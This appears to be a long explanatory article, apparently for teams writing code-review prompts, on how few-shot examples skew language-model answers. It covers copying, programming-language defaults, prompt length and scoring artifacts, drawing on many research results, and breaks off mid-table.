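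Recency bias alone can't explain these results, because if every model favoured the last label, the same orders would have worked badly for all of them. Instead, the orders that worked well for one model didn't predict which would work well for another. Orders' scores with the 2.7 and 175 billion parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05, and one order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next largest. Calibration improved accuracy, but the scores still varied a lot with order. These results are good evidence that the models don't weigh examples ideally, but they only partly support the copying explanation.

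A model also tends to copy the answer of an example that closely resembles the query. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *copying effect*. In one case, the query was a review saying that a player wasn't worth the price, and one of the examples made nearly the same complaint. The model called the new review "great" or "terrible" depending on that example's label.

To measure the effect, the researchers included the review being classified among the examples. When that example had the wrong label, GPT-J gave the wrong label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, did so 81.7% of the time. GPT-J normally mislabeled about 16% of these reviews. These rates may not apply to ordinary prompts, because the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted the review, whereas a model usually predicts the label from the review.

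Lyu and colleagues also found that random labels do much more harm when the examples are chosen for their similarity to the query than when they are chosen at random, which limits the earlier result that random labels do little harm. Many systems use similar past cases from a database as examples, so they may be especially prone to this kind of error. An automated code reviewer that retrieves a similar-looking Java change might repeat the verdict on that change, even if the new one has a different fault.

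But the copying effect doesn't rule out inference. A person who saw the same review labelled "great" might also answer "great", because the prompt's author evidently wants that answer.

### What newer models do

Those experiments used models that are now several years old. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of order on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They tried ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Reordering the examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points, and using different examples produced one of about 2.3. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order than average, though some of its variation may have come from randomness in its answers.

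Two points is much less than the variation Lu and colleagues reported. In their tests, scores for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on film reviews. The comparison is rough, because the two papers used different tasks and because even in 2021 the largest GPT-3 varied by only 0.6 points on the same reviews. That larger model varied by 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Li and colleagues did not test code or any full-size commercial model, so their results provide little evidence about how much order matters to a leading coding assistant.

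Small changes in accuracy can also hide large changes in the answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with the whole block of examples in different places in the prompt. Accuracy improved by up to 6 points when the examples came at the start. Placing them at the end of the user's message changed over 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

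Majority-label bias has also persisted, at least in some settings. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text, using labelled examples to prompt them to diagnose skin lesions and chest X-rays. The models' rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

The bias is less regular in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), which tested a language model as a judge of other models' answers. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the judge accepted far too many answers. An equal surplus of rejections had little effect, and the judge still agreed with the human consensus. The paper attributes this difference to the judge's existing leniency, which the accepting examples strengthen and the rejecting ones work against. If code reviewers are similar, examples that all end in approval would be riskier than examples that all find a fault.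 Tests should include both kinds of examples, because the judge would have seemed unbiased if tested only with the rejecting ones.

*Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can copy more than a label. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), when a worked example shares many words with the query, these models often treat the two problems as the same and reuse the example's steps, and sometimes even its conclusion. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much the reasoning of seven recent models overlapped with the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also appeared in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the figure for Qwen-3.5-Plus was 70.8%. But these prompts were long maths problems without a separate set of examples, and a model has to repeat some of a problem to solve it. Recent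 models therefore still copy a great deal, but it is unclear how much of the copying is harmful.

### Copying can be part of doing the task

A model has to copy some things to follow examples well. To classify a review, a model must work out which label applies and then copy the word the prompt uses for that label. So copying and inference can happen in the same response, and even in the same part of a model.

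Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that do more than repeat text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. At the colon, this head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination, and it often gave little attention to lines that shared a word but had a different combination. Both heads also copied random sequences, the test that defines an induction head. They seem to find earlier text with the same word or the same kind of thing, and continue in the same way.

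Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have separate *token induction heads*, which copy exact text, and *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When the researchers disabled the concept heads, models got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly. When they disabled the token heads, models could no longer copy nonsense and paraphrased ordinary sentences instead of repeating them. In one case, Llama-3-8B had to copy a Python loop that collected every second item of a list. With 32 token heads disabled, it wrote a list comprehension, a more compact Python form with the same meaning.

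This weakens the earlier argument that a reviewer must have inferred a task if it turns Java's null reference into a warning about Python's `None`. Concept heads might instead copy the idea of a missing value, which other parts of the model then express in Python. This is only a possibility, because Feucht and colleagues tested mainly lists of words. If it is right, a fix written in Java and a search for Java's typical faults could both come from copying, by different routes.

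Other evidence suggests that exact copying contributes little to accuracy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* disabled heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling the heads behind function vectors, which carry a compact record of the task, greatly reduced accuracy. Earlier experiments had found that induction heads, which do this copying, mattered too, but some heads do both jobs. When the researchers left the main function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. During training, many induction heads became function-vector heads and none changed in the other direction, so the researchers suggest that copying helps models learn the more abstract mechanism.

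This is strong evidence about accuracy on short answers but not about skew, because a head that the model doesn't need for the right answer could still push it towards the wrong one. The same experiments found that, in all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for using earlier text to predict later text. A model makes many such predictions when it writes a long code review, including predictions of syntax and stock phrases, so induction heads may affect the review's surface more than these accuracy scores suggest.

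### When copying and following a rule give different answers

In most tests, a model that copies a suitable example gives the same answer as one that works out the task. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the two answers differ. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as *-il* for "small", *-or* for "big", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many". The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and asks for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

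They compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models. Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, giving it at least 70% of the combined probability. Eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which group a model belonged to. Pythia 12B gave the copied answer 80%, while the much smaller and more recent Qwen3 1.7B gave it 9%.

Yang and colleagues then prevented the models from using particular parts of the prompt as they answered. Hiding the ending of the closest example had the largest effect on the models that copied, while hiding the requested word, such as "many", mattered more for those that followed the definitions. Hiding the example's ending also moved the second group further towards the correct answer, so the example was still pulling those models towards copying, but the query had a stronger influence. This supports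 the view that both explanations can be true of the same model, in proportions that vary between models.

The balance can also change during training. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested word became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training. The model did not choose the correct answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the answer unaided in 15% of cases until about 3.6 trillion. Different training text can speed up the shift away from copying. When the researchers trained another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on text that included 3% exercises of this kind, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to almost nothing within 50 million tokens. Other training text may encourage copying. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with examples that always resembled the query copied answers from the wrong examples more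 than models trained with random or deliberately contrasting examples did.

These tasks are artificial, and the largest model that Yang and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often a leading model would answer a request for Python with Java. But they suggest that explicitly asking for Python should help more in a model that gives the query greater weight, and that a weak model might follow the nearest example despite the request.

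Preventing a model from copying doesn't necessarily make it produce the right answer. In a smaller version of SmolLM2, Yang and colleagues penalised ten heads that favoured the copied ending. Those heads then gave that ending almost no weight, but the model still never wrote the correct word. It could recognise the parts of the task but not combine them. Similarly, a model that writes Java for an obscure configuration language may have learned too little about that language to do better. Deleting the Java example might then remove the Java but still leave the team with a bad review.

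## Third explanation: the example is blamed for other causes

According to the third explanation, people often blame the example for problems that have other causes. If a prompt contains a Java example and the model answers a Python question in Java, the user will probably blame the example. But the model may tend to write Java anyway, the longer prompt may have made it less accurate, or the scoring program may have marked a good answer as bad. In each case, deleting the example or replacing it with one in Python would change little.

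Errors count as skew only to the extent that the example makes them more frequent. Suppose a team asks for C# code 100 times, with a Java example in the prompt, and gets Java 20 times. If the model also writes Java 15 times out of 100 without the example, the example accounts for only about five of the 20 errors. A team that never runs the prompt without the example would blame the example for all 20.

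### What models write without an example

Wrong-language answers are common enough without examples for this to matter. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, gave ten models programming problems with no worked solution in the prompt. They used six datasets and collected about 75,000 programs in 16 languages. Eight of the models have 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini. The main measure is the *language confusion pass rate*, where a high value means little confusion:

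$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{\text{number of answers in the correct language}}{\text{total number of answers}}$$

On the three BabelCode datasets, which cover 13 languages, this rate ranged from 97.6% for Qwen2.5 14B to 74.3% for StarCoder2, a model built for writing code. StarCoder2 therefore used the wrong language about a quarter of the time even without a misleading example in the prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini, the newest of the ten models, did so about 6% of the time.

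When the models answered in the wrong language, five of them most often used Python, four Java and one JavaScript. Models also switched between languages with similar syntax, such as from C# to Java and from PHP to JavaScript. Depending on the model, 93 to 99% of the wrong-language programs had no syntax errors. Some of these models therefore answer C# questions in well-formed Java without a Java example in the prompt, which is the same error that such an example might be expected to cause.

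In one case, the prompt opened a Java class, asked in a comment for "a java function" to find the last two digits of a factorial, and gave the first line of the method, `public Integer lastTwoDigits(Integer n) {`. The model, a version of CodeLlama 13B, wrote a Python function beginning `def get_last_two_digits_of_factorial(n):`. Everything in the prompt favoured Java, so neither copying nor a sensible guess about the task explains the Python. If the prompt had also included a Python example, almost anyone would have blamed it for the model's switch to Python.

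That version of CodeLlama was *quantised*, which means that its weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on a smaller computer. On BabelCode, quantisation lowered the rate at which StarCoder2 used the correct language from 74.3% to 51.9%, and CodeLlama's rate from 87.0% to 73.6%. Quantisation doesn't always do harm. When the prompt named no language, the full version of Mistral 7B wrote the expected Python 66.7% of the time, and the quantised version 99.9%. A team that starts using a quantised model in the same week that it adds an example could easily blame the example for an effect of quantisation.

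Some of the confusion that Moumoula and colleagues measured may not be real. They identified languages automatically, with 98.2% accuracy, so misidentified programs could account for much of Qwen2.5's 2.4% error rate, though not for StarCoder2's 25.7%. In the test that named no language, three of the models each had one answer out of 880 counted as being in the wrong language. The software labelled all three as Scala, but none was valid Scala, so they may have been misidentified Python. The drift from TypeScript to JavaScript may also partly reflect labelling, because most JavaScript is valid TypeScript.

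It is also unclear how often the models ignored a direct request, because the paper describes the BabelCode prompts as explicit about the language in one place and as lacking a clear specification elsewhere. On HumanEval-XL, whose prompts did name the language, eight of the ten models used the right one at least 98.9% of the time. Defaults seem to matter most when the prompt leaves the language open, as the code-review prompt does for the fix.

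When the models had to translate a program, they wrote in the requested language 98.2 to 99.7% of the time, even though the prompt contained a whole program in another language. Code in another language in the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily change the language of the answer. But a program to translate isn't a sample answer, so a Java example could still have a stronger effect.

### Python where Python is a poor choice

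A model can default to a language even when the task seems to call for a different one. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects in which speed or control over memory matters, including a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. They named no language and collected 100 responses per model for each project. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust. For the trading platform, five of the eight models wrote Python every time.

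When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. So a team that wants to know a model's default has to look at the code the model writes rather than ask which language it would choose.

Defaults also vary with the content of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Python for 89.8% of the tasks across six benchmarks. But on AixBench, whose published solutions are in Java, it used Java for 53.5% of the tasks and Python for 38.8%, even though none of the descriptions named a language. Something about the tasks must have led it to choose Java. A team whose prompt has a Java example probably also has many tasks of this kind, so it might get Java answers because of the tasks rather than the example.

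The same is true within a language. When the researchers asked for the initial code of a web server in Python, 88% of the responses used Flask, a long-established library, and 9% used the newer FastAPI. A developer who puts a Flask example in a prompt and gets Flask back would very likely have got Flask without the example.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Evidence about current models is thinner, but some tilt towards Python seems to persist. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) tested five recent models as coding agents, which write, run and revise code on their own, in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When the target language was unfamiliar, the agents sometimes worked out a solution in Python first. This default affects how they work, but their final answer can still be in OCaml. Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, tested 24 models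 on the same kind of problems in several languages and found signs of "Python overfitting" and large differences in performance between languages. If a model is worse at Rust, its reviews of Rust code will be worse than its reviews of Python code, whatever example the prompt contains.

Defaults cannot explain everything that looks like skew. In several of the experiments on labels and copying, researchers changed only the examples and the same model answered the same queries differently, which a fixed default would not cause. A default also would not lead an assistant to report a financial figure that appears only in its example. Defaults are a much more plausible explanation when the unwanted feature is something models often produce anyway, like Python, Java or a popular library.

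### Whether a longer prompt is to blame

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, and the length could affect the model whatever the examples contain. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of content in 12 open models. The tasks were sorting Ukrainian news texts into seven topics and predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without.

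Ovcharov's method, the *random-text control*, compares three versions of each prompt: one without examples, one with examples, and one with random text of the same length in their place. For each version, it records the model's *hidden state*, a list of numbers taken from its activations at the point where it is about to answer. If $h_0$ is the hidden state without examples and $h$ is the hidden state with either examples or random text, then

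$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(h_0, h)$$

The shift is 0 if the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space, point in the same direction, and 1 if they are at right angles. Ovcharov attributes the shift from random text to length. Subtracting that shift from the shift with examples gives the *content delta*, which Ovcharov attributes to the examples' content.

According to the abstract, length accounts for 40 to 79% of the shift. The paper's measurements support this for only three of the 12 models. For the other nine, the share is 11 to 33%.

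| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Share due to length | Change in accuracy on news, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 61% | no valid answers |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | +14.7 |

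These shares are also less precise than they look. Random text and real examples may move the hidden state in different directions, in which case subtracting one distance from the other doesn't isolate the effect of content. As Ovcharov acknowledges, random text lacks normal syntax as well as meaning and has an unusual mix of tokens, so the control may measure how the model reacts to both gibberish and length.

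Ovcharov mainly argues against the idea that examples do harm by distorting the model's internal state. If that were right, the models with the largest shifts should have gained least from examples, but the total shift was almost unrelated to the gain (a correlation of 0.20). The content delta had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain on news, so models whose states changed more because of the examples' content tended to benefit more. This result is fragile because it rests on ten models, is only just statistically significant, and falls to 0.50 without Granite. On court cases the correlation was 0.59, which is not significant.

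Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that did worse with examples on both tasks. Its accuracy on news was 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them. Ovcharov then blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the examples, so that the model could not draw on them directly when it answered. Accuracy rose to 59.3%. Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples harmed this model while the extra length helped it.

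The evidence for that is weak. The three scores correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers out of 204, and the drop from 119 to 114 was not statistically significant. The blocking was also incomplete. The query's tokens could still attend to the examples before them, so information from the examples could have reached the last token indirectly. Ovcharov used a quantised version of Llama and notes that the quantisation might have caused the harm.

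The examples did little harm in any case. On news, they improved the scores of nine of the ten models with valid answers, and the average gain across all ten was 24 points. On court cases, the two losses were 1.0 and 0.5 points, or about two cases and one case out of 196. So the experiment provides little evidence that longer prompts make models worse, at least at these lengths and on short answers.

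Length also can't explain why an answer comes out in Java rather than another language, though it might make a model less accurate in general. To rule length out, a team could replace the Java example with a Python example of about the same length. If the answers change from Java to Python, their language depends on the content of the example.

### Good answers that a scorer rejects

On the news task, Mistral 7B got only 6.9% right without examples, while random guessing among seven topics would get about 14%. Even a model that reads Ukrainian poorly should do about as well as guessing, so many of its answers may have been in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. If so, some of the 47.5-point gain came from the examples showing Mistral how to write its answer rather than making it better at the task.

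Scoring methods can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. In many multiple-choice tests, the program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and records the most probable letter, without using the model's written reply. A model that would reply "The answer is B" might give "The" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003, so the program would record A. A small change to the prompt could reverse the order of "A" and "B" and so change the recorded answer, while the written reply stays the same.

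Researchers, including Sclar and colleagues (2023), have reported for years that superficial changes to a prompt can change scores a lot. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters on ARC-Challenge, a science test, completely reversed the ranking of four open models. They tested how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 differently worded prompts, and scored the replies both by the usual rules and with a *judge*, another language model that decides whether a reply means the same as the correct answer.

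On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, it averaged about 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent across prompts, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. Rules work well when they recognise different ways of writing the same answer, as they did on MATH, a set of mathematics problems where a program can check whether two formulas are equivalent.

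Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation, which is convincing for average scores on these benchmarks. But in their data, the wording still affected many individual answers. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened for 48%.

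The two results are compatible because gains and losses can cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, whether Gemma answered correctly depended on the wording for seven of the 50 questions, but its average barely changed. A benchmark's makers may care only about the average, but a team has a problem if its reviewer catches a bug under one wording and misses it under another.

The experiment tested rephrased instructions, not examples, so it doesn't show how much of the reported skew from examples is due to scoring. But the same mechanism could easily apply to examples. A model will score higher after an example in the format the scorer expects than after one in another format, even if it understands the questions equally well. If the scoring program looks for a field called `Problem` and a new example calls it `Issue`, every review that follows the example will fail.

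A more tolerant scorer can miss the skew instead. For example, a judge that checks only the meaning might accept a correct answer in German when the team needed English. With code, depending on the dataset, 21 to 63% of the programs that StarCoder2 wrote in the wrong language still passed at least one test of what they were supposed to do, compared with 39 to 76% of those in the right language. Running every program as Java would count all the working Python as failures and make the model look less able than it is, while running each program in its own language would hide the fact that the model ignored the request. A single score therefore can't show both whether an example skewed the language and whether it made the code worse.

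### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results when the example and the query don't match. In the table, the "no effect" column is for the case where the example makes no difference and the cause is a default, a lack of ability or the scoring.

| Difference between example and query | Too narrow a task | Copying | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language: Java example, Rust query | Fixes in Rust, but a search for faults typical of Java | Fixes in Java, especially at the start of a field, with names from the example | The same errors without the example, often in Python |
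| Natural language: German example, English query | Fluent German throughout, if "answer in German" still seems a likely task | German words and phrases taken from the example, perhaps mixed with English | The same choice of language without the example |
| Style: curt example, query from an upset customer | A curt reply in new words | Stock phrases from the example, even where they don't fit | The model's usual tone |
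| Content: example about a null reference, query with a different fault | A warning about missing values, in terms that suit the query | The example's own class names, figures or wording | The same fault missed without the example |

Under the first explanation, a Rust query nearly rules out fixes written in Java, much as a Python query does. But an English query leaves "answer in German" plausible, because a company may well want German replies to English messages. An instruction such as "reply in the customer's language" would remove this ambiguity.

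A Java example is a poor choice for telling skew from a default, because several models drift into Java even without an example. A Lua example would work better with a Rust query. Lua was not the most common wrong language for any of the ten models that Moumoula and colleagues tested, so frequent Lua answers would suggest that the example caused them, while Python answers would suggest a default. The test could still miss some skew, since a model that knows little Lua may be less likely to write it than to write Java.

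An example can also strengthen a default. If a model writes Java for 15% of C# queries with no example, 20% with a Python example and 40% with a Java one, its default rate is 15%. The rise to 20% might come from the longer prompt or from chance, and the further rise to 40% depends on the example being in Java.

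## When the example and the query are in different programming languages

The simplest test of the Java case would give a model the same Python task with a Java example, with a Python example, and with no example. Several experiments on writing code come close to this. There is much less evidence about judging code, which the team with the review prompt wanted the model to do.

### Examples in a different language from the task

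The widest comparison is in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, 2023). The 2025 version includes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had to complete a function after reading three correct functions, often in another language. The researchers paired each of ten example languages with each of ten task languages and used nearly 1,000 problems per pair. They measured *pass@1*, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes the tests. The prompt included the first line of the function in the target language, which clearly showed the model which language to write.

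Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Parallel-SFT* that, in this experiment, examples in another language often did worse than no examples. Baltaji and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They say in their abstract that transfer between languages clearly beats zero-shot, but the averages behind that statement come from a different experiment, in which they trained a much smaller model on one language and tested it on others. For the examples in prompts, they published a heat map of scores for individual language pairs and discussed which languages make the best examples. Wu and colleagues presumably based "often" on that map, and they give neither a count of pairs nor an average loss.

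Even if they are right, the language of the examples may not be the cause, because examples in the correct language can also do worse than none. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* tested four models on 362 questions from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. Each prompt contained five other puzzles with their solutions, always in the language the model had to write. Five random examples lowered pass@1 by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points compared with no examples, for every model and in both Python and Java. Examples that shared many words with the question were little better. Qwen2.5 32B solved 55.0% of the Java questions with no examples, 50.3% with random ones and 51.4% with similar ones. These drops are small, and the paper tested the significance only of increases, not of decreases. Still, if three Java examples lower a model's Python score by four points,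 three Python examples might have lowered it just as much.

Baltaji and colleagues also trained a program to predict which languages would make the best examples for a given target. The most useful predictors were whether programmers write out types in both languages and how many literal values, such as numbers and strings, their programs shared. In Java, and usually in C#, the programmer must state that a variable is a `String` or an `int`, but not in Python. So a Java example should suit a C# task better than a Python example would. But these predictors only help to rank the languages, and even the lowest-ranked example might be harmless.

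Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed a model's weights instead of its prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for programs that pass their tests, and measured how well it wrote Go, PHP and Ruby. The model improved steadily when trained in the target language, but training in a different language helped little and sometimes made it worse. They suspect that the model stores its knowledge of each language too separately. The same content often appears on the web in two human languages, sometimes on the same page, but a source file almost never contains the same program in two programming languages. When they first trained the model on problems that each had solutions in eight programming languages, the later training transferred better, which supports their explanation.

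### When the example contains the solution

Code in another language can help a lot if it solves the same problem. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 164 problems with solutions in five languages. They gave models a correct solution in one language and asked for a solution in another. They tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all with about 7 billion parameters. Average pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 68.1%. A Java solution raised the score on Python by 18.5 points, while a Python solution raised the score on Java by 9.2 points and on C++ by only 2.2. Even with a correct solution in the prompt, the models still failed on almost a third of the problems.

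A larger experiment used 13 languages and nearly 14,000 problems. For each problem, a search program picked the three most relevant pieces of code from a collection in a single language, often including a solution to the same problem. The table shows, for some of the languages, how many percentage points these pieces added to the same three models' average pass@1.

| Language of the supplied code | Writing C++ | Writing Java | Writing JavaScript | Writing Python | Writing TypeScript | Average over all 12 other languages |
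|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | +18.8 | – | +20.5 | +8.9 | +17.9 | +16.1 |
| C++ | – | +20.9 | +21.8 | +9.9 | +18.6 | +15.1 |
| JavaScript | +11.1 | +8.4 | – | +7.6 | +28.3 | +11.3 |
| Python | +7.6 | +13.8 | +3.1 | – | +3.4 | +8.3 |
| PHP | +4.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 | +3.0 | +6.0 | +3.3 |

Java was the most helpful of the 13 languages, and about twice as helpful as Python. Only three of the 156 pairs lowered the score, and the largest loss was 1.7 points. So Java code in a prompt doesn't generally stop a model from writing in another language, at least when the prompt names the language to use.

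The largest gain came from using a JavaScript example to help a model write TypeScript. Zhu and colleagues say that knowledge transfers easily between the two languages because they are similar. But most JavaScript is also valid TypeScript, so a model could get many of these problems right by copying the supplied solution. Two small models that specialise in Python, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, gained even more from this pair, at 45.4 points, but only one point on average over all pairs. Models that could barely use other languages are unlikely to have had a special talent for TypeScript, so copying is the simpler explanation.

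Similar languages can also be a trap. When the researchers removed the comments from the supplied code, the average gain for the three larger models fell only from 11.7 to 9.3 points, and they conclude that comments matter little. A few pairs changed much more:

| Supplied code and target | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin, to write Scala | +6.6 | −8.3 |
| Python, to write Ruby | +7.0 | −5.7 |
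| Kotlin, to write Swift | +4.9 | −4.4 |

These were the only three pairs that lowered the score once the comments were gone. In each, the two languages look alike, but a program in one will rarely run as the other. A model that slipped into Kotlin while writing Scala would produce this kind of loss. Moumoula and colleagues saw models drift from C# into Java even without an example. To confirm that this happened here, someone would have to check which language the failed programs were in.

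The two Python specialists provide the result closest to the Java case. They solved 37.9% of the Python problems without any supplied code, and Java code lowered this by 9.5 points. Code in the other languages also lowered it, and the average drop across all the languages, including Java, was 4.6 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to interference from code that these models couldn't understand. So Java in the prompt can make a model worse at Python, but these two models are small and from 2023, and the three larger models gained 8.9 points from the same Java code.

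None of these gains would carry over fully to a review prompt, because the supplied code often contained the answer. An example review of one null reference gives no information about the bug in the next file. The LeetCode results are a better guide to examples that only show a format, and in those results the examples brought no gain to offset any harm.

### What a model takes from a code example

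An example in a language that a model barely knows can be valuable. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) converted existing sets of programming problems into more than ten languages and reported that few-shot prompting can teach a model a new language. Baltaji and colleagues, who used its problems, credit it with showing that examples greatly reduce the number of programs that fail to compile when a model has not trained on the language. Here the prompt's author wants the model to copy the example's syntax, because the model has nowhere else to get it from.

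Today's leading models have been trained on far more languages, so this benefit should now be largest for private ones. Suppose a team has its own configuration language and uses a Java example in a prompt about it. The Java may mislead the model, and the prompt's only example also shows the model none of the language it needs. Replacing the example with one in the team's language would help for both reasons, so a before-and-after comparison could not show how much of the improvement came from removing the Java.

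When a model already knows the language, the syntax of an example seems to matter less than its content. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* put the correct solution to each puzzle into the prompt and then altered it in various ways. One alteration renamed the variables `var0`, `var1` and so on. Another replaced keywords and operators with English, so that `<=` became "is less than or equal to". These are the results for Java, as the percentage of puzzles solved:

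| Model | Intact solution | Variables renamed | Syntax put into English | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.2 | 96.4 | 93.9 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 69.1 | 48.3 | 66.0 | 34.8 |

Names mattered more than syntax for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder, but both Qwen models lost slightly more when the syntax changed. The paper's conclusion that names matter more therefore holds for only two of the four models. All four did far better with a solution without its Java syntax than with no solution, so most of what they used was not specific to Java.

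A Java example could influence a Python review through its names. Names such as `user` and `getAddress` are made of English words and mean much the same to a model in any programming language. When the researchers replaced the variable names with common but misleading ones, GPT-4o-mini's score on Java fell to 58.3%, well below its score with meaningless names. The models evidently rely on names to work out what an example is about. If a prompt's author translates the example into Python but keeps the users, addresses and null check, most of this content will remain.

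The researchers also checked for copying by measuring how similar the models' programs were, in wording and structure, to the solved puzzles in their prompts. The programs were no more similar to those examples than programs the same models wrote without seeing them. This is evidence against copying when the example solves a different problem, but the test didn't cover a switch of language, because the examples and answers were always in the same one. On tasks from real software projects, when the supplied code included a function with the same name as the one requested, models sometimes copied it as if it were the answer.

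### Moving a program's meaning into another language

A model given a Java example might answer a Python query in Java because it can't separate what the example does from how Java expresses it. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make that separation.

The researchers' prompts began with a description of a programming task and ended with a *suffix*, a few words that were the same in every prompt. The model's activations at the suffix may contain information about the task, although the suffix's own words do not. To test this, the researchers let a model read the whole prompt, then blocked its access to the description and had it write the program. They tested 26 instruction-tuned models, and the best coding models still solved many of the tasks, so their activations at the suffix must have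 contained usable information about what the program should do.

The researchers suspected that this record was roughly a sum of separate parts. For a function $f$, a programming language $\lambda$ and a strategy $s$, such as a loop or recursion, they write the record $Z$ as

$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all tasks. If this is right, subtracting the record for "add up the digits" from the record for "multiply the digits" should cancel everything except the difference between the two functions, provided that the language and strategy are the same. Adding that difference to the record for adding digits in Java should then make the model multiply them in Java, even if the researchers calculated it from other languages only.

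This worked in three recent transformers (two of Google's Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 27B) and in RWKV-7, which has a different design. Differences calculated from other languages generally worked almost as well as those from the target language. The method failed in Pythia 6.9B, an older model with little training on code. Python was never the target, because models write it by default and would have seemed to succeed too often.

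They then replaced the description with a single example, so the model read one program in one language, followed by the suffix. The researchers saved the record from the suffix and inserted it into a new prompt that contained no example and named a different language. The model then wrote a correct program in the new language, and this worked broadly across the languages tested. The researchers had invented two of the four algorithms for each model, so the model must have got those two from the example rather than from training.

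The experiment shows that some models can do this under favourable conditions. The researchers picked the models that coped best without the description, and used only programs those models could already write from the suffix alone. The result is also hard to reconcile with the poor transfer that Wu and colleagues found, though their model, Llama 3.1 8B, is older and smaller, which may explain the difference. In a separate test, Christensen and colleagues trained models on one invented algorithm in Python alone, and the models could then write it in some other languages.

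An ordinary prompt keeps the example in the model's context, which changes how the model responds. The researchers asked each model 40 times for the same function as the example, in the same language, and counted how many answers were identical to the example.

| Model | Identical, example visible | Correct, example visible | Identical, record only | Correct, record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
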